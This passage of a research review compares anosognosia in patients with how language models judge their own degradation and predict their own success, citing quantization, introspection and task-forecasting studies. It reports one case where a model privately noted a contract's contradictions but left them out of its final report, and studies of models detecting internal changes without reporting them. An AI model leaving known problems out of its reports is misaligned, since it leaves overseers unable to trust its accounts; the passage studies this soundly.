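| Primary | The system that makes people conscious of their abilities |
| Secondary, from memory loss | Lasting storage of what people learn about themselves |
| Secondary, from executive impairment | Detection of the mismatch between an event and a belief |

Hannesdottir and Morris found that performance discrepancies were related to scores on memory and executive tests. They concluded that performance comparisons reflect the secondary forms of anosognosia, and that clinicians' ratings and informant comparisons reflect the primary form. This evidence is weak, because the discrepancy scores are calculated partly from performance.

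The model also seems to predict that memory loss should produce a high questionnaire discrepancy but a fairly accurate estimate of test performance, which is nearly the reverse of what Hannesdottir and Morris concluded. Patients who cannot store new knowledge about themselves will describe their old selves on a questionnaire, as in the "petrified self" theory, but they may still remember how a test went a few seconds after finishing it. Leicht cites a 2002 study by Duke and colleagues in which patients with Alzheimer's disease kept some ability to judge their performance on a test they had just taken, but appeared more clearly unaware on questionnaires. Leicht also points out that either secondary form would leave patients with outdated beliefs, so a questionnaire cannot be used to distinguish the two forms or to show that the problem is primary.

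### The case for one mechanism

Tondelli and colleagues found that all their scores were linked to the right hippocampus. They take this as evidence of a single mechanism in Alzheimer's disease, because different impairments should go with damage in different places. This fits a later version of the model in *Anosognosia, autobiographical memory and self knowledge in Alzheimer's disease*, which proposes that patients are unaware partly because they fail to update what they know about themselves.

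Even if all the scan results had survived statistical correction, a shared region would not establish a shared mechanism. The hippocampus shrinks as Alzheimer's disease advances, so it will tend to be smaller in patients who score badly on almost any measure. An earlier review by Zamboni and Wilcock instead found that performance discrepancies mostly went with changes in the frontal lobes, and informant discrepancies more often with changes further back, in the temporal and parietal lobes. But Tondelli and colleagues object that some older studies looked only at frontal regions, and such studies could not have found links elsewhere.

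Memory failure also does not easily explain why patients misjudge a test they have just finished. In Leicht's study, patients overestimated their performance on the word list by 1.7 grades, while healthy volunteers were accurate on average. Supporters of a single mechanism could reply that these patients relied on an old belief that their memory was good, not on the attempt itself. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

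The evidence for separate forms of unawareness is better in stroke. Some stroke patients know about one deficit but not another, and the MUNA separates what patients say from how they go about a task. Alzheimer's disease may not work the same way, since it damages many brain regions at once and nearly always affects memory.

Low agreement between methods is weak evidence for several kinds of unawareness, because unreliable scores and strict cut-offs would produce much of the disagreement anyway. It is a stronger reason to doubt that "has anosognosia" means the same thing in different studies. Until the methods agree better, a diagnosis should specify the deficit and the method, such as "unaware of memory problems compared with his daughter's account". Researchers should also not assume that findings from one method, such as which patients take risks at home, will hold for patients identified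 with another.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could make progress by using several methods to measure awareness of several deficits in the same patients. Suppose that they measure awareness of memory, word-finding and walking, each with a clinician's rating, an informant comparison and a performance comparison. This gives nine scores and 36 correlations between them. Nine of the correlations are between different methods for the same deficit, nine are between different deficits measured by the same method, and 18 differ in both respects. The explanations predict different patterns:

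| If the scores mainly reflect | Same deficit, different methods | Same method, different deficits | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general lack of awareness | High | High | High |
| Separate awareness of each deficit | High | Low | Low |
| Habits of answering or rating | Low | High | Low |
| Random error | Low | Low | Low |

Hannesdottir and Morris's theory predicts that clinicians' ratings will correlate with informant comparisons, and that performance comparisons will correlate mainly with one another. But a pessimistic caregiver who influences both the clinician's rating and the questionnaire would produce the same pattern. To separate these explanations, the study would need a clinician who has not spoken to the caregiver and a second informant, such as a nurse.

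A study comparing these measures in the same patients would need to ask them about their performance both straight after a test and the next day, to distinguish patients who don't notice their mistakes from those who notice them but don't retain what they learned about themselves. The researchers should keep self-ratings and test results separate in the analysis, choose patients whose deficits are about equally severe, and repeat every measure to estimate its reliability.

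This requires many more patients than anyone has yet tested with all three methods. With 32 patients, an observed correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value from 0.06 to 0.66. With 200, the range would be 0.28 to 0.51, narrow enough to tell a weak relationship from a strong one.

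## Asking language models whether they have been degraded

AI researchers can deliberately degrade a language model to test whether it detects the damage, whereas clinicians cannot damage a patient's brain for this purpose. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, October 2026) degraded four models by a known amount and then asked them about it. This study is the closest AI counterpart to interviewing a stroke patient.

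A language model calculates its answers with billions of numbers called weights, each usually stored in 16 bits. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the model less precise. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the values are 0.1 apart at 4 bits, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and one of 0.04 becomes 0. At 8 bits the values are about 0.0055 apart, and the same two weights become 0.231 and 0.039.

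With this kind of impairment, researchers know which models they have altered, so the reference standard doesn't depend on a relative's mood or an examiner's judgement. They can also ask the original model the same questions.

### Three questions, each in 240 versions

Izawa and colleagues asked each model whether it had any internal modification, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they were 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. They wrote 240 versions of each question. For the two yes/no questions, they combined ten introductions, four instructions, three answer formats and two orders of the options. The question about bits had one answer format and six orders of the options. The models answered every version three times, each time giving one letter and a brief reason.

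The four models were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, where the last number is the size in billions of weights. The researchers interviewed each one first undamaged at 16 bits, then damaged at 8 and 4 bits. They made the damaged versions with plain rounding and with two algorithms, GPTQ and AWQ, that use sample text to limit the damage. They turned off step-by-step reasoning, though leaving it on might have helped the models.

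No model could reliably identify its own state. The 8-bit versions answered much as the 16-bit ones did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but the rate hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. The results varied widely between algorithms, with error margins of almost 20%.

The undamaged models also gave wrong answers about themselves, so a damaged model's answers are hard to interpret without the undamaged model's answers for comparison. Suppose one model answers yes 70% of the time when asked whether it is quantized, both at 4 bits and at 16 bits. Its answers contain no information about its state. Another model answers yes 30% of the time at 4 bits and 5% at 16 bits. It is wrong more often than the first model at 4 bits, but its answers depend on the damage and would distinguish the two states with an AUROC of 0.625.

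A wrong answer may also be a guess rather than a denial. The introductions to the yes/no questions stated that both answers were equally likely, and the questions had no "I don't know" option, so a model with no information about its state had to guess.

Interviewing the undamaged model corrects for answering habits it shares with the damaged one, but not for habits that the damage creates. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, quantized two much smaller models and gave them multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. At 4 bits, the smaller model chose option A 78% of the time, regardless of the option's content. Because Izawa and colleagues shuffled their options, a model that always chose A would call itself quantized half the time. If the undamaged model called itself quantized only 10% of the time, the rise to 50% would look like awareness.

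An earlier study, *Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization* (Poon and Xu, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that many models accurately detect their own compression, especially with reference examples. Izawa and colleagues object that the examples revealed the answers and that the study did not compare its results with chance.

### Whether the models had a deficit

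Before clinicians ask about a paralysed arm, they establish that it is weak, as Pacella and colleagues did with their test of muscle strength. Izawa and colleagues did the equivalent by giving every version two benchmarks. The results on one of them, MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in many subjects, show how uneven the damage was:

| Model | Score at 16 bits | Average change at 8 bits | Average change at 4 bits | Largest drop in any version |
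|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | +0.2 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 | −0.1 | −4.6 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | −6.4 | −11.0 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −15.7 | 43.3 |

Gemma's loss at 8 bits comes almost entirely from AWQ, which seems incompatible with the model. No other 8-bit version changed by more than 0.6 points on either benchmark. Khan and colleagues also found that 8-bit storage lowered their two models' scores by only 0.7 and 0.4 points. Most 8-bit models therefore had hardly any deficit to be unaware of, so their failure to report quantization is not evidence of anosognosia.

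The questions also concern the damage, such as how many bits the model's weights have, rather than the deficit it caused. A stroke patient who knows that her arm is paralysed but not which artery was blocked does not have anosognosia. Similarly, a model that cannot tell how many bits its weights have may still be aware of its deficit.

The best cases for testing awareness are the versions with large losses. Qwen3-32B, for example, lost 43 of its 69 points after 4-bit rounding. But the main results average each model's answers over all the quantization algorithms, so they combine this version with two that lost less than three points each.

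Izawa and colleagues think the changed answers at 4 bits probably come from severe loss of performance and not from awareness. This explanation doesn't fit Qwen3-8B, the model they single out, which changed its answers but lost only 1.3 points on average. Llama-3.1-8B lost more and hardly changed its answers. Quantization may have shifted Qwen3-8B's preference for one answer without doing much harm to its other abilities. That would still not be awareness, but it would mean that benchmark scores can't be used to tell which models' answers to trust.

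Khan and colleagues' results come closer to unawareness of a deficit. They took the probability that a model gave to its chosen answer as its confidence, and compared this with how often it was right. These are the figures for the smaller model, which has 0.6 billion weights:

| Precision | Correct answers | Average confidence | Bias, in percentage points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 49% | 68% | 18 | 0.69 |
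| 8 bits | 49% | 67% | 18 | 0.68 |
| 4 bits | 35% | 68% | 33 | 0.56 |
| 3 bits | 25% | 77% | 51 | 0.50 |

Guessing among four options would score 25%. At 3 bits, the model had lost all of its ability and was more confident than before. The larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, also scored close to chance at 3 bits, but its confidence fell from 91% to 62%, so damage can also lower confidence.

Milder quantization may do little harm to self-assessment. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits. Across four subjects, the AUROC of its confidence ranged from 0.64 to 0.68 at 16 bits and from 0.62 to 0.71 at about 5 bits.

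### Showing a model its own work

Some patients with anosognosia become aware of their paralysis when they watch a video of themselves. Izawa and colleagues tried something similar by having each model answer a benchmark question, then asking it the same three questions about itself with its answer still in view. The models' answers about their own state hardly changed.

The text may have contained very little evidence for the models to detect. A classifier trained to identify the precision from the text was right slightly less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Similarly, a patient would learn little from a video in which the arm moved normally. However, the researchers tested the classifier only with GPTQ, which does the least damage. Text from Qwen3-32B after 4-bit rounding might contain much clearer evidence.

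Using the models' internal activity on identical prompts, a second classifier identified their precision almost perfectly from the first quantized layer onwards. Quantization therefore leaves a clear trace in a model's internal activity even when the text shows almost none.

Izawa and colleagues then trained the models to report their precision. The reports were perfect for the versions used in training, but 8-bit versions made with other algorithms all reported 16-bit precision. The training also made undamaged models more likely to report that they had been modified. The models had learned to match answers to traces, much as a patient can learn the expected answers to an interview without becoming more aware.

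### A graded scale for models

A counterpart of the Bisiach scale for models would need a model with a substantial deficit, and questions about what the model can do instead of how its weights are stored. The grades could be:

- **0:** the model reports a problem in reply to a general question about how well it is working.
- **1:** it reports the problem only in reply to a question about the affected ability, such as arithmetic.
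- **2:** it acknowledges the problem only after it has attempted some tasks and seen the results.
- **3:** it still reports no problem.

A single answer could be due to chance, so researchers would have to repeat each step many times with both the damaged and the undamaged model. The grade would be set by the first step at which the damaged model reports a problem clearly more often than the undamaged one. Suppose the damaged model reports a problem 6% of the time after the general question, 22% after the specific one and 70% after the demonstration, compared with 5%, 20% and 15% for the undamaged model. The damaged model would then get a grade of 2.

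A model shown that it failed 18 of 20 tasks will agree that it did badly, but this doesn't establish that it has been degraded, because the tasks may have been hard for undamaged models too. A patient can compare a paralysed arm with the other arm, or with how it used to work, but a quantized model has no memory of working at 16 bits, so the examiner would have to show it the undamaged model's answers alongside its own.

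Some evidence suggests that comparison helps. Izawa and colleagues trained undamaged models to recognise text from quantized models. When shown answers from all three precisions side by side, the trained models picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, but they identified the precision of a single text only 35% to 39% of the time. These models had special training and were judging other models' text, so the results don't show that a damaged model would recognise its own decline.

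The examiner could also ask about each attempt before revealing the result. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* quotes such a question from Feinberg's scale: "Please try and move your left arm for me. Did you move it?" Asking a model whether it has just solved a problem would similarly distinguish a model that does not notice its failures from one that notices them but does not draw conclusions about its abilities.

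### Not detecting and not reporting

A model may say that nothing is wrong because it has not detected the damage, or because it has detected the damage but this information does not affect its answer. The internal trace that Izawa and colleagues found does not show which explanation is correct, because a classifier can use differences that the model itself does not use.

Experiments with another known change come closer to an answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern for a particular concept to a model's internal activity, then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the settings that worked best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time.

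Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, did this with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and removed the pattern before asking. The final probability of a "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so the answers alone would suggest complete unawareness. The researchers also measured which answer the model favoured at each layer. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% a few layers before the end, then fell sharply. When the prompt explained how a model might detect such a change, the final probability rose to 39.9% after an injection and only 0.8% without one.

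This is much better evidence of detection without reporting than a trained classifier provides, because it uses the model's own tendency to answer "yes" or "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a possible reason why models don't report what they detect. Some internal features promote "no" by default, and the model answers "yes" only if an injected concept suppresses them. No single prompt will get every model to report what it has detected. The explanation that helped Qwen lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

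A "yes" also needs checking, because it may reflect a general tendency to agree. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used absurd questions, like the VATA-M's about juggling or jumping over a lorry. At one setting, a model with an injected concept said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so a tendency to agree explains only part of the effect. When it named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" three-quarters of the time, which suggests that it had detected a change without identifying it. A quantized model might do the same, so a general question about modification is a fairer test than one about bits.

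Models can also recognise a problem in their work and leave it out of their report. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, May 2026), five copies of a model each reviewed part of a document, and their reviews were combined into a single report. One contract had four contradictions between distant sections. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in private notes that the contract was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath" and listed the sections responsible. The report mentioned none of the four contradictions. Fukui compares this to anosodiaphoria, or indifference to a known deficit.

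The comparison is only partly convincing. The defect was in the contract, not the model, and a model can notice that a contract is one-sided without noticing that its clauses contradict each other. One of the four contradictions was that disputes had to go both to arbitration and to a court in Tokyo, which has little to do with favouring one side. Fukui also could not measure how often this happens, because the automated judges were too unreliable. Still, the example is a good reason to collect private notes as well as final reports, since the report alone would have made the model look entirely ignorant of the contract's problems.

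Fukui's figures also show that a rise in reported faults does not establish better detection. From the oldest to the newest of five Claude configurations, the share of missed contradictions fell from 94% to 74%, but false alarms about sound documents rose from 1% to 9%. The ability to tell faulty documents from sound ones was about the same in the oldest and newest configurations, with sensitivity scores (d′) of 0.59 and 0.66. The newer models were mainly readier to report a fault, which would have looked like better detection if the test had included only faulty documents.

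## Asking language models to predict whether they will succeed

Most people who use a language model need to know which tasks it will fail. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues investigated whether models can predict this. They had models estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question, called P(IK) for "I know", and found that models can predict which questions they will answer correctly.

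Barkan and colleagues tested models on programming tasks instead of questions. In three experiments, models predicted their success before a task, after a series of successes and failures, and at every step of a long task.

### Before the attempt

In the first experiment, the models predicted their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Barkan and colleagues told them not to solve the problem yet and warned that failing later would be "a very costly mistake". The researchers chose this wording to encourage careful estimates without telling the models to avoid overconfidence.

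All the models overestimated their success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and tended to be better at making this distinction, but most Claude models were worse at it than several Llama and GPT models. In the Llama and GPT families, neither overconfidence nor the ability to make this distinction showed a trend with capability. A model that writes better programs is therefore not necessarily better at predicting which programs it can write.

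This experiment is the closest counterpart to a test of anticipatory awareness, because the model has to foresee a difficulty using only a description and what its training taught it about programming and language models. The match is inexact because a patient's overestimate usually reflects a belief that used to be true, while a model's may reflect one that was never true.

Luck also limits how high the AUROC can go if the model attempts each task only once. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each task in one half of a test and a 20% chance for each task in the other half, and it forecasts these probabilities exactly. If we pair each success with each failure, the success has the higher forecast in 64% of pairs, the two are equal in 32%, and the failure has the higher forecast in 4%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and no forecaster could do better.

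### Why reasoning had to be switched off

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often where the user cannot see it. If a researcher asks such a model only to predict whether it can write a program, it can write and check the program in its hidden working, then state how likely it is to be right. The model is then judging an attempt it has already made, like a patient who is asked whether he can tie a knot and ties one behind his back before answering. The patient's answer would show whether he had noticed the result, but not whether he could have foreseen it.

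For this reason, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero in the first two experiments for every model that had one, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results may therefore not apply to the same models with reasoning switched on. Switching it off prevents a secret attempt at the task, but it also removes reasoning that a model could have used to consider which kinds of program it tends to get wrong.

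A better solution is to choose tasks that no model can finish by thinking alone. Suvarna and colleagues used terminal tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository, in which the model must type commands and respond to what the computer does. The models saw only the task description and gave their forecast as a single number. The researchers averaged five forecasts for each task, which reduces random variation, and compared the average with the model's success rate over up to 32 attempts.

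| Model | Success, easier benchmark | Forecast | Bias | Success, harder benchmark | Forecast | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 | 62% | 77% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 | 32% | 56% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 | 22% | 63% | 41 |

(The forecasts here are the success rate plus the bias, which is in percentage points.)

All three models were more overconfident on the harder benchmark, but only by two or three points. The benchmarks had only 100 and 89 tasks, so a change that small could be due to chance. More impressively, Tmax-9B's average forecast fell by about 22 points when its success rate fell by 24, so its forecasts reflected most of the extra difficulty.

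The models' forecasts differed much less than their abilities did. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2's success rate was 31 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its forecast was only six points higher. Its smaller bias is therefore mostly due to better performance, which confounds discrepancy scores in patients in the same way. Tmax-9B makes this especially clear because it is Qwen3.5-9B with extra training on terminal tasks. On the same benchmark, that training raised the success rate by 13 points and lowered the forecast by only three.

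The same arithmetic will make newer models look less overconfident as their success rates rise. A model that succeeds at 90% of tasks cannot have a bias above 10 points, even if it forecasts 100% every time. GLM-5.2 is among the newest models with published forecasts of this kind, and stronger ones have come out since. A smaller bias in those models would not be enough to show that they know their limits any better.

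Suvarna and colleagues report Brier scores for these forecasts, but not an AUROC. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on the easier benchmark, and the two small models scored 0.30 and 0.40. Forecasting 73%, GLM-5.2's actual success rate, for every one of its tasks would have scored 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.20, slightly better than the model's own forecasts.

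Part of GLM-5.2's score comes from its bias. Lowering all of its forecasts by 13 points would reduce the score by 0.13², to about 0.19. Removing the bias in the same way gives about 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.26 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.25 and 0.24 for a constant forecast. These two models' corrected forecasts are therefore hardly better than a constant, and possibly worse. This suggests weak discrimination but doesn't measure it, because forecasts that are too extreme can score this badly and still put the tasks in roughly the right order.

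### Earning more by declining more

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts, one at a time. Each contract was for one program and paid a dollar if the program worked, but cost a dollar if it did not. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result and its total profit so far. All of this stayed in the conversation for the next contract.

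The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that none had, with a few tasks replaced for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Nine contracts allow 512 (2⁹) possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and each model went through every order once, so half of the contracts were worth accepting. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, as would one that declined every contract, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

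Claude Sonnet 3.5 began by accepting far too many. By the fifth contract it accepted about half, and its profits rose. Yet its AUROC did not improve, and its forecasts fell only a little. An invented model that receives 100 contracts shows how this is possible:

| Forecast | Contracts the model can fulfil | Contracts it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 15 |
| 80% | 15 | 35 |

If the model accepts every contract, it gains $50 and loses $50. If it accepts only those with a forecast of 90%, it gains $35 and loses $15, for a profit of $20. Its forecasts are the same in both cases, with a bias of 35 points and an AUROC of 0.70. They already contained the information needed to make a profit, and the model used it by requiring a higher forecast before accepting a contract.

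The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, though their AUROC rose only slightly. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and earned about nothing. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, and several smaller models became worse with experience at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. On the ninth contract, every model's average forecast of success was still above 50%.

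Barkan and colleagues explain the declined contracts by risk aversion. If a model is equally willing to accept or decline at a forecast of p, the value it places on losing a dollar can be calculated. Set the value of its present wealth to 0 and of gaining a dollar to 1, and call the value of losing a dollar u. Indifference means that

p × 1 + (1 − p) × u = 0

At a threshold of 50%, u is −1, so losing a dollar is as bad as gaining one is good. At a threshold of 85%, u is −0.85 / 0.15, or about −5.7, so the model would have to weight a loss nearly six times as heavily as a gain.

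A simpler possibility is that the forecasts are inflated and the models allow for this when deciding. If a model habitually says "85%" to mean an even chance, declining at 85% involves no risk aversion. Barkan and colleagues found that nearly all of each model's decisions followed a threshold in its forecasts, and they take this as evidence that the forecasts are reliable reports. But inflated forecasts would also produce a consistent threshold, as long as they were in the right order. The models also had to state the forecast and then the decision in the same reply, which would encourage them to make the two consistent.

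Some stroke patients rated themselves too highly on the VATA-M but chose mostly one-handed tasks on the errand choice test. A model that predicts an 80% chance of success but declines the task resembles these patients. An examiner who recorded only the prediction would underestimate how well the model takes its limits into account.

The experiment also resembles asking patients to predict a task again after they have failed it. Unlike patients, the models could not miss or forget a failure, because every result was stated in the conversation and stayed there. The instructions even said that a failed contract "indicates that you were overconfident". When forecasts stayed high, the models must therefore have given the evidence too little weight or had a habit of giving high numbers.

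The match is poor in other ways. Kirsch and colleagues' patients predicted the same action again, whereas each contract was for a different program, so a failure on one is weaker evidence about the next. A model that declines a contract also gets no result from it, so the most cautious models get the least evidence. The instructions also urged the models to be more judicious after failures, so a model may accept fewer contracts because it is following instructions, not because it has learned anything about itself. Researchers could check this by falsely telling some models that they had failed at easy tasks. A model that then declined only easy tasks would be learning from the specific results it was given, while one that declined all tasks more often would only have become more cautious.

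### During the task

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had models attempt 499 repairs to real software. Each model worked as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself, one command at a time, with a limit of 70 commands. After each command it estimated the chance that it would eventually succeed, and it gave a final estimate after handing in its work. No model can complete such a repair in a single round of hidden reasoning, so the researchers could leave reasoning on for some of the ten models.

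Contrary to the researchers' expectation, most models' forecasts did not improve as they worked through each task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose over the early steps and later fell below its starting value. Their predicted chance of success rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, which opened a gap between successes and failures, but it then rose slowly on the failures too, which closed the gap. Most of the OpenAI models got better at distinguishing successes from failures as they worked. The models that used reasoning did no better than the others on either overconfidence or AUROC.

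Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report exact figures for three newer models on 100 harder repairs. Their method differs in that a second copy of the model makes the forecasts. Before the attempt, it can read the code but not run or change it. During the attempt, it sees the work so far, and afterwards it reviews the finished repair. Each cell gives the bias in percentage points, followed by the AUROC:

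| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% success) | Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | +35, 0.62 | +77, 0.53 | +37, 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way through | +32, 0.53 | +65, 0.49 | +31, 0.62 |
| Halfway | +28, 0.51 | +58, 0.64 | +10, 0.52 |
| Three-quarters | +12, 0.53 | +45, 0.64 | −10, 0.52 |
| After the attempt | +39, 0.58 | +55, 0.51 | +34, 0.55 |

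A low bias can be misleading, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5. The model's average forecast fell from 58% to 17% during the task, so at some point in the second half it must have matched the true success rate of 27% almost exactly. A clinician who measured bias at that moment would have found no unawareness. But the forecasts were barely better than chance at separating successes from failures, and they fell slightly further on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed. Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern "cold feet".

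Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the attempt averaged 99%, which left almost no room to give easier tasks a higher number. An AUROC near 0.5 may therefore reflect a habit of giving high forecasts as much as a lack of information.

In all three models, forecasts made before the attempt distinguished successes from failures better than those made after it, even though the models could see the finished repair when making the later forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the copy making the first forecast gave a 45% chance of success and noted that the repair depended on an exact technical name that it could not look up. The copy that reviewed the finished code found the logic sound and gave an 82% chance, but the repair failed.

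The general claim is not established, despite the striking example. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex before the attempt runs from 0.50 to 0.75, and none of the differences between before and after is statistically significant. If there were no real difference, the differences would still point the same way in all three models about a quarter of the time. Gemini's rise from 0.49 to 0.64 during the task could also be due to chance.

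The two studies also found different changes in confidence during a task. Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models became more confident, while all three of Kaddour and colleagues' models became less confident. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also differed in who made the forecasts. In the first study, the model doing the work made them. In the second, another copy of the model made them while watching the work, with instructions to look for signs of confusion. Researchers would have to collect both kinds of forecast on the same attempts to find out whether this explains the different results. The distinction hardly matters before an attempt, because a fresh copy has as much information about the model as the model itself has. Once work has begun, the second copy is an outside observer, more like a therapist watching a patient than like the patient.

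For this reason, Barkan and colleagues' third experiment is the better counterpart to emergent awareness, but not a close one. A patient with emergent awareness notices a particular difficulty, often without being asked, whereas the models had to answer the same question after every command. A falling forecast also does not show what the model has noticed. A closer test would record whether the model notices each mistake as it occurs, as Hart and colleagues did with brain-injured patients. It would also need to record false alarms, because, as Claude Opus 4.5 showed, a model can grow more doubtful whether its work is good or bad.

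### After the task

Few studies have given people and models the same test. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) asked 164 people, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to guess what quick sketches were meant to show. Each model did the task 30 times. After five practice sketches with the answers revealed, the people and models predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. They then guessed all 20 without feedback and estimated how many they had got right.

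| Average out of 20 | People | ChatGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted beforehand | 13.1 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
| Right answers | 12.4 | 12.5 | 0.9 |
| Estimated afterwards | 12.9 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Typical error beforehand | 3.0 | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Typical error afterwards | 2.4 | 3.7 | 13.5 |

The typical error measures how far off an estimate was but not in which direction, so one player's overestimate cannot cancel another's underestimate. By this measure, ChatGPT-4 predicted its score more accurately than people did, but estimated it less accurately after playing. People improved slightly after playing. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article from the researchers' university, Bittel quotes Cash's illustration of someone who predicts 18, gets 15 and afterwards estimates 16. In the sketching game, however, the average estimate fell by only about a quarter of a sketch.

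Gemini's result is the most extreme, and its first prediction is as remarkable as its second. It got fewer than one sketch in 20 right. If the practice sketches were about as hard, it would have got all five wrong in roughly four games out of five, and it was shown the right answers each time. Yet it first predicted that it would get ten right. Like the models that kept accepting contracts, it made little use of clear evidence that it was failing.

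Players also rated their confidence in each guess. Although the models overestimated their totals, these ratings distinguished their correct guesses from their wrong ones to some extent, with an AUROC of 0.76 for ChatGPT-4 and 0.74 for Gemini, compared with 0.79 for people. Gemini's figure is imprecise because it made only about 28 correct guesses in 600. ChatGPT-4's figure is more precise, and it means that the model's ratings of single guesses contained information that its estimate of the total did not reflect.

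A model can also predict its total score well but be poor at telling which of its answers are right. In another of Cash and colleagues' studies, Gemini 1.0 Ultra predicted the winners of nine Oscars 15 times. On average, it expected to get 6.13 right and got 6.13 right, but its AUROC was only 0.58. ChatGPT-3.5 slightly overestimated its total and had an AUROC of 0.75. Since all 15 rounds covered the same nine awards, a single surprise winner could have changed either figure considerably.

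Cash and colleagues suggest that people improve because they can feel whether a task is going well, and that models have no such experience. This explanation may be right, but models do not always become more confident after an attempt. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, only GPT-5.2-Codex had a higher bias after the repair than before it. Several of Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models discriminated much better when reflecting on work they had just submitted than during the last steps of that work. Cash and colleagues tested older chatbots, and the sketching game required them to read images, which was then a fairly new ability.

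Suvarna and colleagues found a clearer case of good foresight followed by poor recognition. Qwen3.5-9B realistically gave itself an 18% chance of solving a terminal task that it solved in only one of 32 attempts. But when it read the records of those attempts, without its private reasoning, it rated 31 of the 32 as successful. A patient with this pattern would be a counterexample to Crosson's pyramid, in which foresight depends on recognition. However, the model was judging finished records rather than monitoring itself for errors as it worked.

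When Qwen3.5-9B picked the most promising of its own 32 attempts at each task in the easier benchmark, 54% of its choices were successful, compared with 42% for a random choice and 85% for a perfect judge. GLM-5.2 reached 65% with the same records, so the records contained evidence of failure that Qwen3.5-9B did not use.

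## Do a model's predictions concern itself or only the difficulty of the task?

Suppose a language model attempts 100 programming tasks. Half of them are easy, and it has a 90% chance of solving each one. The other half are hard, and its chance is 10%. A forecaster who has never seen this model at work, but can tell easy tasks from hard ones, predicts an 80% chance for every easy task and 30% for every hard one. On average, the results will look like this:

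| | Forecast | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 80% | 45 | 5 |
| Hard tasks | 30% | 5 | 45 |

Of the 2,500 pairs of a success and a failure, 2,025 are in the right order and 450 are tied, so the AUROC is (2,025 + 225) / 2,500, or 0.90. The bias is only five points. None of the coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested had an AUROC above 0.64, so a model that made these forecasts would seem to have very good self-knowledge. But within each half, easy or hard, all the forecasts are the same, so the AUROC is 0.5.

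Nobody could do better if the 90% means that luck decides each attempt. But it may mean that the model always solves the same 45 easy tasks and always fails the other five, because they need a programming library that it confuses with another. Someone who knew this particular model could then pick out those five, but a general sense of difficulty would not help.

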